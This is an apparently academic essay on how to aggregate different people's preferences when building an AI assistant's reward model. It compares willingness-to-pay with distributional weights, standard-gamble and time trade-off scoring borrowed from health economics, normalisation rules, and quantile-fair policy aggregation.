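Keeping the payments in dollars brings back the problem of wealth. Suppose Ana would pay $10 to get response E instead of the reference response and Ben would pay $4, but a dollar is worth four times as much to Ben. In units of what a dollar is worth to Ana, Ana gains 10 and Ben gains 16. For response F, Ana would pay $7 and Ben would pay $5, so their gains are 7 and 20.

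| Rule | E, in dollars | F, in dollars | E, in welfare | F, in welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | **14** | 12 | 26 | **27** |
| Smallest gain | 4 | **5** | **10** | 7 |

Correcting for wealth reverses the results of both rules, in opposite directions. The sum of dollars gives too much weight to Ana. Fleurbaey, Luchini and colleagues (2013) make this familiar objection in *Evaluation of health policies*, where they argue that adding up willingness to pay gives priority to the preferences of the richest. Gain-based maximin errs the other way, favouring Ben because his payments are small, just as it favoured careless raters because their ratings were noisy.

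Egalitarians can't rely on this mistake to help the poor. If Ana, who is rich, would pay $3 to avoid some response and Ben, who is poor, would pay $2, Ana's loss is larger in dollars, but her welfare loss is 3 and Ben's is 8. When every available change hurts somebody, as happens with an efficient reference, maximin over unweighted dollars protects the rich.

The standard correction multiplies each person's payment by a distributional weight. Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) makes the case for weights that reflect how much more a dollar is worth to people with lower incomes. A common formula is

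weight_i = (income_i / median income)^(−ε)

where ε sets how fast the value of a dollar falls as income rises. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* lists estimates of 1.0, 1.3 and 1.5. If Ana earns four times as much as Ben, these make his dollar worth 4, 6.1 or 8 times hers. In the example, all three lead gain-based maximin to E and the sum to F, so the choice of ε would matter only in closer cases.

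Governments have not settled whether to use distributional weights. Dudley (2025), in *Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis*, records that the United States issued revised guidance on regulatory analysis that included the weights in November 2023, and rescinded the guidance in February 2025. In Britain, the Department for Transport's *The role of distributional weights in transport appraisal* (2026) reviews a method for applying them to transport projects.

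Using weights still requires comparing people. Fleurbaey points out that practitioners often take the inverse of income as the value of a dollar, which is the formula with ε = 1, without explaining what makes one person's utility comparable with another's. The formula also gives the same weight to two people with equal incomes, even if one of them spends half their income on medicine.

### Samuelson's objection to adding up money

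Economists also use money to measure how well off a person is. A money metric is the smallest income that would make someone as well off as they are now, at a fixed set of reference prices. Paul Samuelson helped develop the measure, but Caradonna and Raines quote him calling summing it across people a "perversion".

In an example from Fleurbaey, adding up money metrics favors making two equal people unequal. The two have the same tastes over two goods, x and y, and each person's well-being is the smaller of x and y + 1. Both start with one unit of each good, and with reference prices of 1 both have a money metric of 1. Now move a tenth of a unit of x from one person to the other. The loser's money metric falls to 0.9, but the winner's rises to 1.2, because the cheapest bundle that reaches the winner's new level contains more of both goods. The total rises from 2 to 2.1, so the transfer counts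 as an improvement under the sum. Under maximin it counts as a loss, because the minimum falls from 1 to 0.9.

*Who's afraid of aggregating money metrics?* (Bosmans, Decancq and Ooghe, 2018) describes two opposite reactions to this problem. Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson concluded that welfare analysis based on money metrics is flawed. Marc Fleurbaey and François Maniquet took the same result as an argument for maximin or leximin, since only absolute priority for the worse-off guarantees that every transfer from a richer to a poorer person with the same tastes counts as an improvement. Bosmans, Decancq and Ooghe reject the demand that every such transfer must count, because some transfers waste resources. They prove that if the requirement covers only transfers that preserve efficiency, a rule can use money metrics with any degree of aversion to inequality short of absolute priority.

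Caradonna and Raines add that money metrics may lack a common unit even when everyone faces the same reference prices. In their example, two tax reforms raise the same revenue from three households, one of which has twice the income of the others. The sum of money metrics is higher when the tax falls on the good on which the rich household spends least. But the other tax does less harm if an equal percentage rise in consumption counts as an equal gain for everyone.

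For an assistant, the closest measure to a money metric is the equivalent income described earlier, with a reference response in place of good health. *Equivalent income and fair evaluation of health care* tests equivalent income in a pilot survey and derives distributional weights from it. The measure gives a level for each person, so maximin can use it directly. But if Ana earns $80,000 and Ben $20,000, a few dollars' difference between responses cannot change who is worse off, so maximin counts only Ben's preferences. A builder who wants to judge only what the assistant contributes has to leave income out of the score and use it only to set how much a dollar counts for each person.

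### People say they would pay more than they do

Whitfill and Slocum's labellers never paid anything. Economists call the gap between stated and real payments hypothetical bias, and they have measured it many times:

- Murphy, Allen and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, found a median ratio of stated to real payments of 1.35 in 28 studies. The mean was 2.60, because a few ratios were very large.
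- Kanya, Saghera and colleagues (2019), in *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods*, found an average ratio of 3.2 in their review of 50 papers and a pooled estimate of 1.79, and warn that many studies elicited the stated and real payments in different ways.
- Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, found an average overstatement of 21% in 77 studies.
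- *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, which covers 87 studies, puts stated payments at about twice the real ones.

If everyone overstated by the same factor, gain-based maximin would make the same choice, because a common multiplier cancels. The bias matters if it differs between people or grows with the amount, and Murphy and colleagues found that it grows with the amount. In one set of their predictions, people who state $10 would pay about $10, while people who state $32.50 would pay only half that. One stated gain may therefore be more than three times another when the real gain is only about 1.6 times as large.

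Survey designers can reduce the bias. In *Understanding hypothetical bias*, Penn and Hu (2018) analysed 131 studies and found that it helps to warn people about overstating, tell them that their answers will have consequences, or ask afterwards how certain they are. In *Adjusting and Calibrating Elicited Values Based on Follow-up Certainty Questions*, Penn and Hu (2023) found that these certainty questions can eliminate the bias or even overcorrect it.

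Real payments would be better still. In a method that Schmidt and Bijmolt describe, a participant names a price and the experimenter then draws one at random. If the drawn price is no higher than the named one, the participant must buy at the drawn price. Participants do best by naming the most they would pay, because any other price can only lead to a bad purchase or a missed good one. Responses are awkward to sell this way, because a rater who has read both already has the better one. A builder could instead sell a month's use of one version of the assistant in place of another.

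Even this would not make people answer honestly if their answers also influenced the policy. Gain-based maximin favours whoever seems to gain least, so raters have an incentive to understate what a response is worth to them. A builder can weaken this incentive by collecting payments from a sample of people whose answers set the scale for others.

### Tokens, waiting time and compensation

Giving everyone 100 tokens to divide among possible improvements removes differences in wealth. It also treats everyone's total stake as equal, which may be fair but is stipulated rather than measured. If the assistant's answers matter ten times as much to Ben as to Ana, he still has only 100 tokens.

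The value of a token also depends on the list of improvements. If Ana has 100 tokens and cares three times as much about one improvement as about another, she gives them 75 and 25. If the list also includes a third improvement that matters to her as much as the first two together, the first two get only 37.5 and 12.5. A list with many items that matter to Ana thus makes each of her gains look small, so gain-based maximin favours her. Tokens also have no use outside the exercise, so people will spend them all even if every improvement is trivial.

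Whitfill and Slocum also tried giving a reference improvement the value 1 and asking people to value other improvements relative to it. This avoids both the fixed total and the influence of the list. But it assumes that the reference improvement is an equal gain for everyone. If it is worth three times as much to Ben as to Ana, all his other gains are recorded at a third of their proper size relative to hers.

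Waiting time measures strength of preference between an assistant's answers better than most goods would. A builder can ask how many minutes someone would wait for the better answer, and then make them wait. Everybody has the same number of hours in a day, but giving up a minute is harder for a carer with two jobs than for someone with a free evening. Waiting can also make the answer less useful, so someone with a gas leak will not wait an hour for better advice, however much better it is.

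The last substitute is to ask how much money a person would need to accept the worse response. With quasilinear utility, this amount equals their willingness to pay. With the logarithmic utility of the earlier example, Ben would pay $63 for an improvement worth 1 but would want $172 to give it up. The compensation he asks for can exceed what he owns, so it distinguishes better between very bad answers. Asking both questions also tests the method's assumption that a dollar's value is constant, since a large gap between the two amounts suggests that it is not. Hypothetical bias is harder to judge here, because Murphy and colleagues found too few studies of compensation to include them in their analysis. Richer people will also still ask for more.

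### Combining a payment unit with a shared zero

For maximin, the most useful version counts payments from one reference response that everyone shares:

s_i(y) = λ_i · w_i(y_ref → y)

Here w_i(y_ref → y) is the amount person i would pay to get y instead of the reference, and it is negative if they would pay to keep the reference. λ_i is the estimated value of a dollar to them. As with win rates against a reference, everyone's scores have the same zero point.

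The builder needs payments for only a few pairs, because comparisons already give each person's gains in units of choice noise and the payments convert those units into dollars. If Ben's reward model puts a response two points above the reference and he would pay $6 to get it instead, one of his points is worth $3. Using several pairs makes this rate more reliable, and choosing them from different topics shows whether the rate is the same across topics. If Ben's points are worth $3 on recipes and $30 on medical questions, the builder should convert the two topics separately.

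These scores support gain-based maximin if the value of a dollar is roughly constant for each person, the weights are about right, and people overstate their payments to a similar degree. Ordinary maximin also requires everyone to be equally well off at the reference, which payments cannot show. Responses E and F gave Ana gains of 10 and 7 and Ben gains of 16 and 20, so gain-based maximin picked E. If Ana is at 0 at the reference and Ben is at −12, E leaves Ana at 10 and Ben at 4, while F leaves Ana at 7 and Ben at 8. Ordinary maximin then picks F, even though their payments are the same.

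## Placing responses between two fixed outcomes

Payments show how strongly people prefer one response to another, but the builder still has to work out what a dollar is worth to Ana and to Ben. A standard gamble uses risk in place of money. The builder fixes a good outcome H and a bad outcome L, then offers each person a choice between response y for certain and a lottery that gives H with probability p and L otherwise. The builder varies p until the person finds the two options equally good, and that probability becomes the person's score for y.

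### Why the probability is the score

In expected utility theory, a lottery is worth the average of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. At the point of indifference, therefore,

r_i(y) = p·r_i(H) + (1 − p)·r_i(L)

Setting r_i(H) to 1 and r_i(L) to 0 gives r_i(y) = p. If we leave the two values open and solve for p, we get

p = (r_i(y) − r_i(L)) / (r_i(H) − r_i(L))

This is the formula given earlier for two anchors. Any other reward function that ranks all lotteries in the same order has the same points of indifference, so it can differ only in the values it gives to H and L. With ratings, the formula relied on equal distances on a slider representing equal differences in value, but here the probabilities determine those differences.

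Lotteries also suit language models because a policy is a set of lotteries, one for each prompt. Whitfill and Slocum prove that a person's preferences over policies satisfy the axioms of expected utility if and only if they follow the average of some reward, summed over prompts. This result supports averaging one person's gamble scores for a prompt, whereas averaging Likert scores is hard to justify in the same way.

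### One elicitation

Suppose Ben asks an assistant about a rent increase. H is an answer that a housing lawyer writes for his case, L is an answer that tells him nothing new, and G is the assistant's response.

| Chance of the lawyer's answer in the lottery | Ben's choice | Ben's score for G |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | G | above 0.50 |
| 75% | the lottery | below 0.75 |
| 62.5% | G | above 0.625 |
| 68.75% | the lottery | below 0.6875 |

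After four choices, the score is about 0.66. Each choice halves the remaining interval, but if Ben slips on the first one, the later choices cannot repair the mistake. A safer method is to collect more choices and fit

P(person i picks y over the lottery) = sigmoid(k_i·(s_i(y) − p))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a lottery as the second option. Here s_i(y) is the score, and k_i measures how consistently the person chooses. Because p is known, the data determine both. If Ben picks G over the 50% lottery 88% of the time and over the 75% lottery 27% of the time, the log-odds are 2 and −1. The two equations give k = 12 and a score of 0.67.

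The value of k also lets the builder place rewards learned from ordinary comparisons on the scale from L to H. One point of Ben's Bradley–Terry reward equals 1/12 of the distance from L to H, so the builder needs lottery questions for only a few responses. This assumes that Ben chooses as consistently between a response and a lottery as he does between two responses. A pilot should check this, since lotteries are harder to think about.

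### The standard gamble and the time trade-off in health

Health economists have used such questions the longest. They compare treatments by quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which are years of life multiplied by a weight for the person's health. The weight is 1 for full health and 0 for being dead. In the standard gamble, as *The Impact of Underlying Conditions on Quality-of-Life Measurement* describes, a person chooses between living T years with a chronic condition and taking a treatment that either restores normal health for those T years or kills them immediately. Someone who is indifferent between the two when the treatment has a 75% chance of success gives the condition a weight of 0.75.

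The time trade-off replaces the risk of death with a shorter life. A person compares ten years with the condition to T years in full health, and if they find the two equally good, the condition gets a weight of T/10. For someone who finds six healthy years as good as ten with the condition, the weight is 0.6, provided that every year counts equally.

*A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues, 2026) used this method to value health states for the United Kingdom. The EQ-5D-5L is a questionnaire that describes health at five levels on each of five dimensions, such as mobility and pain, which makes 3,125 possible states. Researchers interviewed 1,200 adults about 102 of these states and used a statistical model to value the rest. Each participant valued ten states, according to ISPOR's *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*. The worst state had a value of −0.567,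 well below the value of being dead.

These weights affect which treatments patients get. NICE, which assesses medicines for the health service in England, has adopted the new method (Lamb, 2026, *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*). Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo (2026), in *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England*, recalculated 39 earlier decisions with the new weights. The QALYs gained from cancer treatments rose by 12.5% on average. For non-cancer treatments that improve health without lengthening life, they fell by 37.5%, which raised the cost per QALY by 61.4%. The anchors are still 1 and 0, but the new weights put most states closer to full health, so curing a condition adds fewer QALYs and living longer with it adds more.

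### States worse than dead

Some people would rather die at once than live in a particular state for any length of time. A standard gamble can measure this preference by offering a choice between certain death and a lottery that gives full health with probability p and the state otherwise. At indifference, 0 = p·1 + (1 − p)·u, so the weight u is −p/(1 − p). The weight is −1 for a person who is indifferent when p is 50% and −9 for one who is indifferent when p is 90%, and it has no lower limit as p approaches 100%.

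Early time trade-off studies had the same difficulty. They compared immediate death with T healthy years followed by 10 − T years in the state, which gives the state a weight of −T/(10 − T). Jakubczyk (2022), in *What if 0 is not equal to 0?*, mentions weights as low as −39, which correspond to 9.75 healthy years and three months in the state. One such answer cancels thirty-nine answers of 1 in an average, so researchers rescaled the negative weights to between −1 and 0 with a formula that Jakubczyk calls rather arbitrary.

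Newer studies put ten healthy years before the state instead. In an example from Schneider's *The QALY is ableist* (2021), someone is indifferent between five healthy years and ten healthy years followed by ten in the state. The state's weight is then (5 − 10)/10, or −0.5. The lowest possible weight is −1, because the number of healthy years can't fall below zero. *Introducing the composite time trade-off* (Janssen, Oppe and colleagues, 2013) combined this question with the ordinary one for states better than death. Of its 121 participants, 98% found the instructions clear.

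A floor of −1 stops a few extreme answers from dominating an average. But it suits maximin badly, because it gives everyone at the bottom the same score, and maximin needs to distinguish between those people.

The number of states below zero also depends on whom researchers ask. In an older British set of weights, based on the general public's answers, 84 of 243 states rank below being dead. In Sweden, about 45,000 people valued the state they were in, and even the worst state got 0.34. Schneider objects to using the public's negative weights to make decisions about patients. If the public gives Alice's condition −0.1, a treatment that lets her live ten years longer counts as a loss of one QALY, however much she enjoys her life. A builder can avoid this problem by letting people place only the responses to their own requests.

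### Why the two methods disagree

Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias?*, asked 97 students to value the same three states by both methods. The students gave higher weights in the standard gamble every time:

| Health state | Gamble | Time trade-off | Gamble, corrected | Time trade-off, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildest | 0.750 | 0.665 | 0.506 | 0.492 |
| Middle | 0.706 | 0.605 | 0.456 | 0.442 |
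| Most severe | 0.518 | 0.390 | 0.319 | 0.279 |

The corrections deal with three ways people depart from the assumptions. Loss aversion affects both methods. People tend to treat the certain option as their starting point and weigh a loss from it more heavily than a gain, so they demand better odds in the gamble and give up fewer years in the time trade-off. People also distort probabilities, treating a large chance as smaller than it is and a small one as larger, which affects only the gamble. The time trade-off depends on how people value years. If someone cares less about distant years, they give them up more readily, and the weight comes out too low. In this experiment, though, correcting for this lowered the weights, probably because students cared most about the first years they would lose.

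For an egalitarian rule, loss aversion is the most troubling of the three. If we ignore the distortion of probabilities, the correction for the gamble is

u = p / (p + λ(1 − p))

where λ is the weight of a loss relative to a gain. The median student had a λ of 2, and the middle half ranged from 1.00 to 3.52. Suppose a response is truly worth 0.6 to three people. With a λ of 1, a person states 0.60. With 2, the answer is 0.75, and with 3.52 it is 0.84. The most cautious of the three looks best served, so maximin gives that person the lowest priority. I would expect this error to matter more than the average gap between the two methods, because it differs from person to person.

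After the corrections, the differences between the methods were no longer statistically significant, but only when Lipman and colleagues measured each student's attitudes without assuming a particular curve. With standard curves, gaps of about 0.1 remained. The corrected weights may also be wrong, since the mildest state gets about 0.5, compared with 0.876 in a national Dutch study. Also, 29 of the 97 students gave some state a lower value than another that was at least as bad on every dimension. *Correcting for discounting and loss aversion in composite time trade-off* (Lipman, Attema and Versteegh, 2022) later extended the corrections to states worse than dead, in a study of 150 members of the public.

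### Equal end points are a policy choice

Even perfectly answered lottery questions only place a response between a person's own two end points. As with any pair of anchors, Ana's and Ben's scores are comparable only if each end point is as good for Ana as it is for Ben, and no lottery question can test that.

Health economists stipulate that a year of full health has the same value for everyone. In *Interpersonal comparability of health state utilities*, Schneider and van Hout presume that the aim is equality between people, but argue that the rule is unfair. It does have egalitarian appeal, because a healthy year counts the same for a rich patient and a poor one, or for someone who loves life and someone who merely puts up with it.

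Jakubczyk illustrates one reason with two friends who value the worst health state in the questionnaire. Measured from full health, Rachel finds that state twice as bad as being dead, and Ross finds being dead twice as bad as that state. On a scale where full health is 1 and being dead is 0, Rachel's weight for the state is −1 and Ross's is 0.5. The average of −0.25 places the state below being dead, even though the two opinions are mirror images. Rachel has more influence because the distance from full health to dead is the unit, and her scale extends two units down while his extends one.

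Jakubczyk proposes a scale on which everyone's largest possible loss has the same size. For Rachel that loss is the worst state, and for Ross it is death. On the usual scale, Rachel in the worst state is worse off than Ross dead, so maximin gives Rachel priority. On Jakubczyk's scale they are equally badly off, so maximin favors neither. In data from 1,252 Polish respondents, the change raised the weight of the worst state from about −0.41 to −0.25 in simple models, and from −0.45 to −0.11 in a more elaborate one. Jakubczyk accepts that choosing which properties a scale should have is a normative decision, so the new scale still rests on a stipulation.

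The same objection applies to an assistant. Suppose Ana and Ben ask about rent, and their well-being is measured on a shared scale. A useless answer leaves Ben at 0 but Ana at 6, because she can look up the law. An expert's answer brings both to 10. If Ana scores a response at 0.5 and Ben scores it at 0.7, Ana is worse off according to the gambles, but on the shared scale Ben is worse off, at 7 compared with Ana's 8.

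A builder can defend using the same end point scores for everyone only if the score measures what the assistant adds, as with a refusal that scores zero for everyone. Here, that means measuring how far the assistant has moved each person from a useless answer towards an expert's. The defence also assumes that the assistant owes each person the same fraction of what it could do for them, whatever they have at stake, and that principle needs a separate argument.

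### Choosing the two outcomes for an assistant

Even health scales could use a lower anchor other than death. *Drop Dead* (2020) calls anchoring at death an arbitrary choice from the early days of the field, argues that it makes studies hard to conduct and interpret, and finds that other states have better properties. Anyone designing a new reward scale needs two outcomes that everyone understands in the same way, with most candidate responses falling between them.

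Using a harmful answer and an expert's answer as the two fixed outcomes can cause two problems, depending on how bad the harmful answer is. If it is as bad as a fatal drug dose, people will accept hardly any risk of it. Someone who would accept at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of the harmful answer to replace a dull answer with an expert's gives the dull answer a score of 0.999, and nearly every other response will also score close to 1. *Individual Utilities of Life Satisfaction Reveal Inequality Aversion Unrelated to Political Alignment*, which used standard gambles on levels of life satisfaction, dealt with this problem by giving the second-lowest state a score of 1 while estimating the scores. If death were 0 and the best state were 1, very cautious people's scores could be so close together that rounding made them look equal. If the harmful answer is milder, such as bad legal advice, it may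 not be equally bad for everyone, because Ana will spot the error while Ben may lose his home.

A refusal is easier to standardise, and harmful answers can score below it, just as some health states score below death. Suppose a refusal scores 0 and the expert's answer scores 1. If Ben is indifferent between a certain refusal and a lottery with a 90% chance of the expert's answer and a 10% chance of a harmful one, the harmful answer scores −9. The builder should keep such scores instead of copying the floor of −1 used for health states, but should also repeat the question, because one careless reply could decide a maximin choice. Money prizes would also work as end points, but they bring back the differences in wealth.

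The expert's answer also needs a description. Since Ana and Ben need different answers, it should mean an answer that an expert writes for the particular person. I prefer to describe both ends by what they do for the person, as "an answer that leaves you where you started" and "a correct answer that settles your question in a form you can use". Most ordinary responses lie between these two, and the risk is mild enough for people to use the whole range of probabilities.

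Scores from different prompts also need weights before the builder averages them. If every prompt runs from 0 to 1, settling a question about a recipe counts as much as settling a medical question about a drug dose. To find the weights, the builder can ask Ben to choose between having the recipe question settled for certain and having the medical question settled with probability q. Whichever question isn't settled gets a useless answer. If Ben is indifferent at q = 0.1, the recipe question's whole range is worth a tenth of the medical question's, so the builder should give his recipe scores a tenth of the weight.

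We found no published trial that used lottery questions to rate language model outputs. Whitfill and Slocum suggest inferring ratings from lottery choices as future work. A first trial could include some real lotteries. The lottery could decide which version of the assistant a rater gets for the next month, since a rater who has already read an answer cannot lose it. If raters pretended to dislike the current version to gain priority, they would risk ending up with a worse one.

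The trial should also measure some responses twice, using different gambles. Suppose Ben scores a middling answer M at 0.5 and finds response G as good as a lottery with a 40% chance of H and a 60% chance of M. Expected utility theory implies a score of 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7 for G. If he scores G at 0.85 using a gamble between H and L, his attitude to risk distorts at least one of the scores, and the builder should not use them to decide whether he is worse off than Ana.

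## Rescaling without an anchor, and rules that need no comparison

Sometimes people have good reasons to reject the claim of equality that each available anchor relies on. A builder can then rescale each person's rewards using that person's own statistics, replace rewards with ranks, or settle for a guarantee about average welfare.

### Three ways to rescale

Let min_i, max_i, mean_i and sd_i be the minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation of person i's rewards over the available responses.

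| Method | Rescaled score | What it makes equal for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Range, or the zero-one rule | (r_i(y) − min_i) / (max_i − min_i) | the worst and the best response |
| Variance | (r_i(y) − mean_i) / sd_i | the average and the spread |
| Mean to maximum | (r_i(y) − mean_i) / (max_i − mean_i) | the average and the best response |

Any constant added to a person's rewards and any positive multiplier cancel in these formulas, so comparisons provide enough data as long as each person's choice noise is stable. Lottery questions give the zero-one score directly if each person's own worst and best responses serve as L and H.

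According to *Fair Utilitarianism*, Arrow credited the zero-one rule to Abraham Kaplan in 1951. Adding up the zero-one scores gives relative utilitarianism. *Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) shows that this is the only rule that satisfies a weakened version of Arrow's axioms. In the example of Ana and Ben, responses A, B and C all total 1, so relative utilitarianism ranks them equally.

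*On relative egalitarianism* (Sprumont, 2012) applies leximin to the same scores and selects B, which gives each person 0.5. Its main axiom applies when people disagree about two options and everyone finds a third, compromise option better than the one they like less but no better than the one they like more. Society must then rank the compromise at least as high as whichever of the two it ranks lower.

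### A response that nobody would choose

Suppose the model could also write response E, which reveals Ben's private details. Ana scores it 0 and Ben scores it −18. The table gives the lower of their two rescaled scores for each of the original responses.

| Method | A, B, C without E | Choice | A, B, C with E | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 0, 0.5, 0 | B | 0.9, 0.5, 0 | A |
| Variance | −1.22, 0, −1.22 | B | 0.45, 0.30, −0.90 | A |
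| Mean to maximum | −1, 0, −1 | B | 0.65, 0.20, −0.60 | A |

E never wins, but it changes the winner under all three methods. With range normalisation, Ben's scale now runs from −18 to 2, so A rises from 0 to 0.9 for him. Every option except E now appears to serve him well, so maximin no longer gives him priority and picks Ana's favourite.

Some dependence on the list of options is hard to avoid. Dhillon and Mertens give up the part of Arrow's independence condition that prevents a ranking from responding to how strongly people prefer one option to another. Sprumont gives an example where the dependence seems right. Two people disagree about options a and b, and symmetry makes society indifferent between them. Then option c becomes available. The person who prefers a ranks c last, and the other ranks it first. Now b is a compromise between a and c, which is a reason for society to prefer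 it to a.

E provides no such reason. Sprumont's framework includes only options that are ethically acceptable, roughly the lawful ones, so the builder should remove E before computing anyone's scale. Range normalisation then has a practical advantage, because a new response affects the scores only if somebody finds it better than their previous best or worse than their previous worst. Means and variances change even when the new response only rewords an existing one. A builder who uses them has to decide how much weight to give each response, for instance according to how often the untuned model writes it.

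### Equal say

The case for rescaling is that everyone should have the same influence on the outcome. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, call this the principle of equal say. They mostly discuss how to weigh rival moral theories, but the mathematics is the same for people. One motive is to limit a "utility monster", a person whose preferences are so strong that they would otherwise decide everything. Another is that there may be no fact about whose preferences are stronger, and people still need a way to reach an equitable agreement.

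Giving everyone an equal say does not by itself imply the zero-one rule. Sen pointed out that it would be just as symmetric to set each person's worst option at 0 and make the utilities of all their options sum to 1. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues answer that some methods treat people more evenly than others. Suppose Ana finds nine responses equally good and one bad, while Ben finds one good and nine equally bad. Their preferences are mirror images, but if each person's utilities are rescaled so that the distance from mean to maximum is 1, the distance from worst to best is 10 for Ana and 1.1 for Ben.

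Range normalisation treats these two alike but fails in another case. Suppose Ana rates five of ten responses good and five bad, while Ben rates one excellent, one terrible and eight exactly in between. Under range normalisation, a choice between a good and a bad response counts as a full point for Ana, but most choices count as half a point or nothing for Ben. Scaling both people's ratings to a variance of 1 instead makes the distance from worst to best 2 for Ana and 4.5 for Ben. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues tentatively prefer variance normalisation for this reason and because it follows from natural axioms under both of their definitions of equal say.

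Their argument is about sums, where only the unit of each person's scale matters. Maximin also depends on levels. Setting everyone's average to zero is a further assumption, and the principle of equal say does not justify it.

### Unequal stakes

The main objection, as with equal end points for lotteries, is that rescaling ignores how much people have at stake. Suppose that, on a shared scale which the builder cannot observe, the available responses leave Ana between 9 and 10 and Ben between 0 and 10. Maximin on the zero-one scores has to choose between F and G:

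| Response | Ana, zero-one | Ben, zero-one | Ana, shared scale | Ben, shared scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.4 | 0.8 | 9.4 | 8 |
| G | 0.5 | 0.5 | 9.5 | 5 |

It chooses G, which gives Ana a tenth of a point more than F and Ben three points less, although Ben was already worse off than Ana under F.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman (1995), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, used this unfairness to argue against the theory that well-being is the satisfaction of preferences. He claimed that the zero-one rule is the only way to compare how well people's preferences are satisfied, that the rule is unfair, and that a theory of well-being which permits only unfair comparisons must be wrong. In a critical note, Ruth Weintraub disputes the first and third claims, and argues that the third would also undermine other plausible accounts of what is good for people. Cotton-Barratt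 and colleagues also reject the first claim, because variance normalisation is an alternative. Even if both replies are right, a builder still faces the unfairness, because variance normalisation also ignores overall stakes.

Part of the problem goes away if the builder rescales over all prompts together. Suppose Ana and Ben disagree about two prompts. Ana values getting her way at 10 on the first and 1 on the second, while Ben values getting his at 1 and 10. After rescaling within each prompt, both conflicts look even, so the system might as well toss a coin for each, which gives each person an expected total of 5.5. Serving Ana on the first prompt and Ben on the second gives them 10 each. Rescaling over both prompts shows that this is better, because each person then gets 10 out of a possible 11, a score of 0.91.

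Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer such broad scales partly because they let some decisions matter more than others. They also prove that any method which rescales within each decision can rank A over B, B over C and C over A in three separate choices. But broad scales still give each person the same total stake, so they cannot reflect that the assistant matters more to Ben's life than to Ana's.

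Rescaling in general has two further problems. Gustafsson, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, argues that variance normalisation can recommend a sequence of choices that is worse than the opposite sequence according to every moral theory involved. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* notes that no efficient normalisation is immune to lying, except one that lets a single party dictate. For example, with zero-one scores and maximin, Ben can look badly off by scoring everything except his favourite close to 0.

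### Ranking a policy by the share of policies it beats

Ranking policies does not require measuring how large a gain is. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) ranks a policy for each person by the share of all possible policies that it beats, measured as a volume because there are infinitely many policies.

For a single prompt with responses A, B and C, every policy is a point in a triangle. The corners are the policies that always give A, B or C, and the other points are mixtures of these. Ana's average reward is 2 at corner A, 1 at B and 0 at C. The policies that give her 1 form a line from B to the middle of the opposite side. This line cuts the triangle in half, so B beats half of all policies for Ana. The policies on this line also give Ben an average of 1, so B beats half of all policies for him too.

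In tasks with many steps, each coordinate is how often a policy takes a given action in a given situation. The possible policies form a many-dimensional shape with flat faces, but a person's average reward is still a weighted sum of the coordinates.

Adding a constant to Ben's rewards or multiplying them by a positive number does not change which policies he prefers, so it leaves these shares unchanged. But the method needs more than Ben's ordering of single responses, because he would prefer B to more of the mixtures if he valued it almost as much as C. The builder has to know the relative sizes of the gaps between Ben's rewards, which the builder can infer from comparisons only through the noise in his choices.

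### Quantile fairness

A policy is q-quantile fair if, for every person, it is at least as good as a fraction q of all policies. Alamdari and colleagues look for the policy with the highest q, which amounts to maximin on ranks:

1. Sample many random policies and compute each person's average reward under each one.
2. Choose a trial value of q, such as 50%, and find the reward that each person would need for a policy to beat that share of the sample.
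3. Use a linear program to check whether one policy gives everyone at least the reward they need.
4. Raise q if such a policy exists, lower it if not, and repeat until q stops changing.

If several policies reach the highest q, the method picks the one with the largest sum of rewards. This tie-break depends on people's scales again, so the builder would have to rescale the rewards before adding them.

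However many people there are, some policy is better for each of them than at least 1/e (about 37%) of all policies. The policy at the centre of gravity of the set of policies has this property. Branko Grünbaum proved that any flat cut through the centre of gravity of a convex shape, such as this set, leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side. For each person, one such cut separates the policies they like less than the central one from those they like more, so the central policy beats at least 1/e of all policies.

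Alamdari and colleagues also state that no better guarantee is possible, but their example does not establish this. In it, each person wants a different response, and mixing the responses equally beats more than 1/e (about 37%) of the policies for everyone, and about 63% when there are many responses. The claim does follow if each person instead objects to a different response. Under any policy, somebody then gets the response they object to at least as often as under an equal mixture. For that person, the policy beats at most a little over 37% of the alternatives when there are many responses.

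### The proportional veto core

The proportional veto core gives groups veto power in proportion to their size. A group with 20% of the people can veto roughly the worst 20% of policies. More exactly, it can block a policy if all its members prefer every policy in some set to the blocked one, and that set makes up slightly more than 80% of the total volume. The core consists of the policies that no group can block.

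To find one, each of the n people in turn removes the policies they like least from those that remain, until they have removed just under 1/n of the original volume. Some policies are always left, and the builder picks the one with the highest total welfare. In the triangle, Ana removes nearly all of the half where she gets less than 1. Ben then removes nearly all of the other half, beginning with corner A, which leaves a thin strip of policies that give both of them about 1.

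The core protects isolated individuals less than quantile fairness does. One person among a hundred can be sure only of avoiding the worst 1% of policies, unless others share their objection. The core suits a builder who cares about sizeable minorities with common interests and does not want one unusual person to determine the policy.

### The warehouse experiments

Alamdari and colleagues tested these ideas in a simulation where an inspector prevents accidents at five warehouses but can visit only one at a time. Each simulated person cares about some of the warehouses, and a randomly drawn multiplier scales that person's penalties. The results below are averages over ten simulated environments. The Gini index measures inequality and is 0 when everyone does equally well. Nash welfare here is the geometric mean of people's scores, and higher is better.

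| Rule | Gini, five people with one warehouse each | Nash welfare | Gini, ten people with random sets | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of raw rewards | 0.439 | 0.050 | 0.202 | 0.574 |
| Leximin on raw rewards | 0.286 | 0.221 | 0.213 | 0.466 |
| Borda count by volume | 0.023 | 0.536 | 0.103 | 0.680 |
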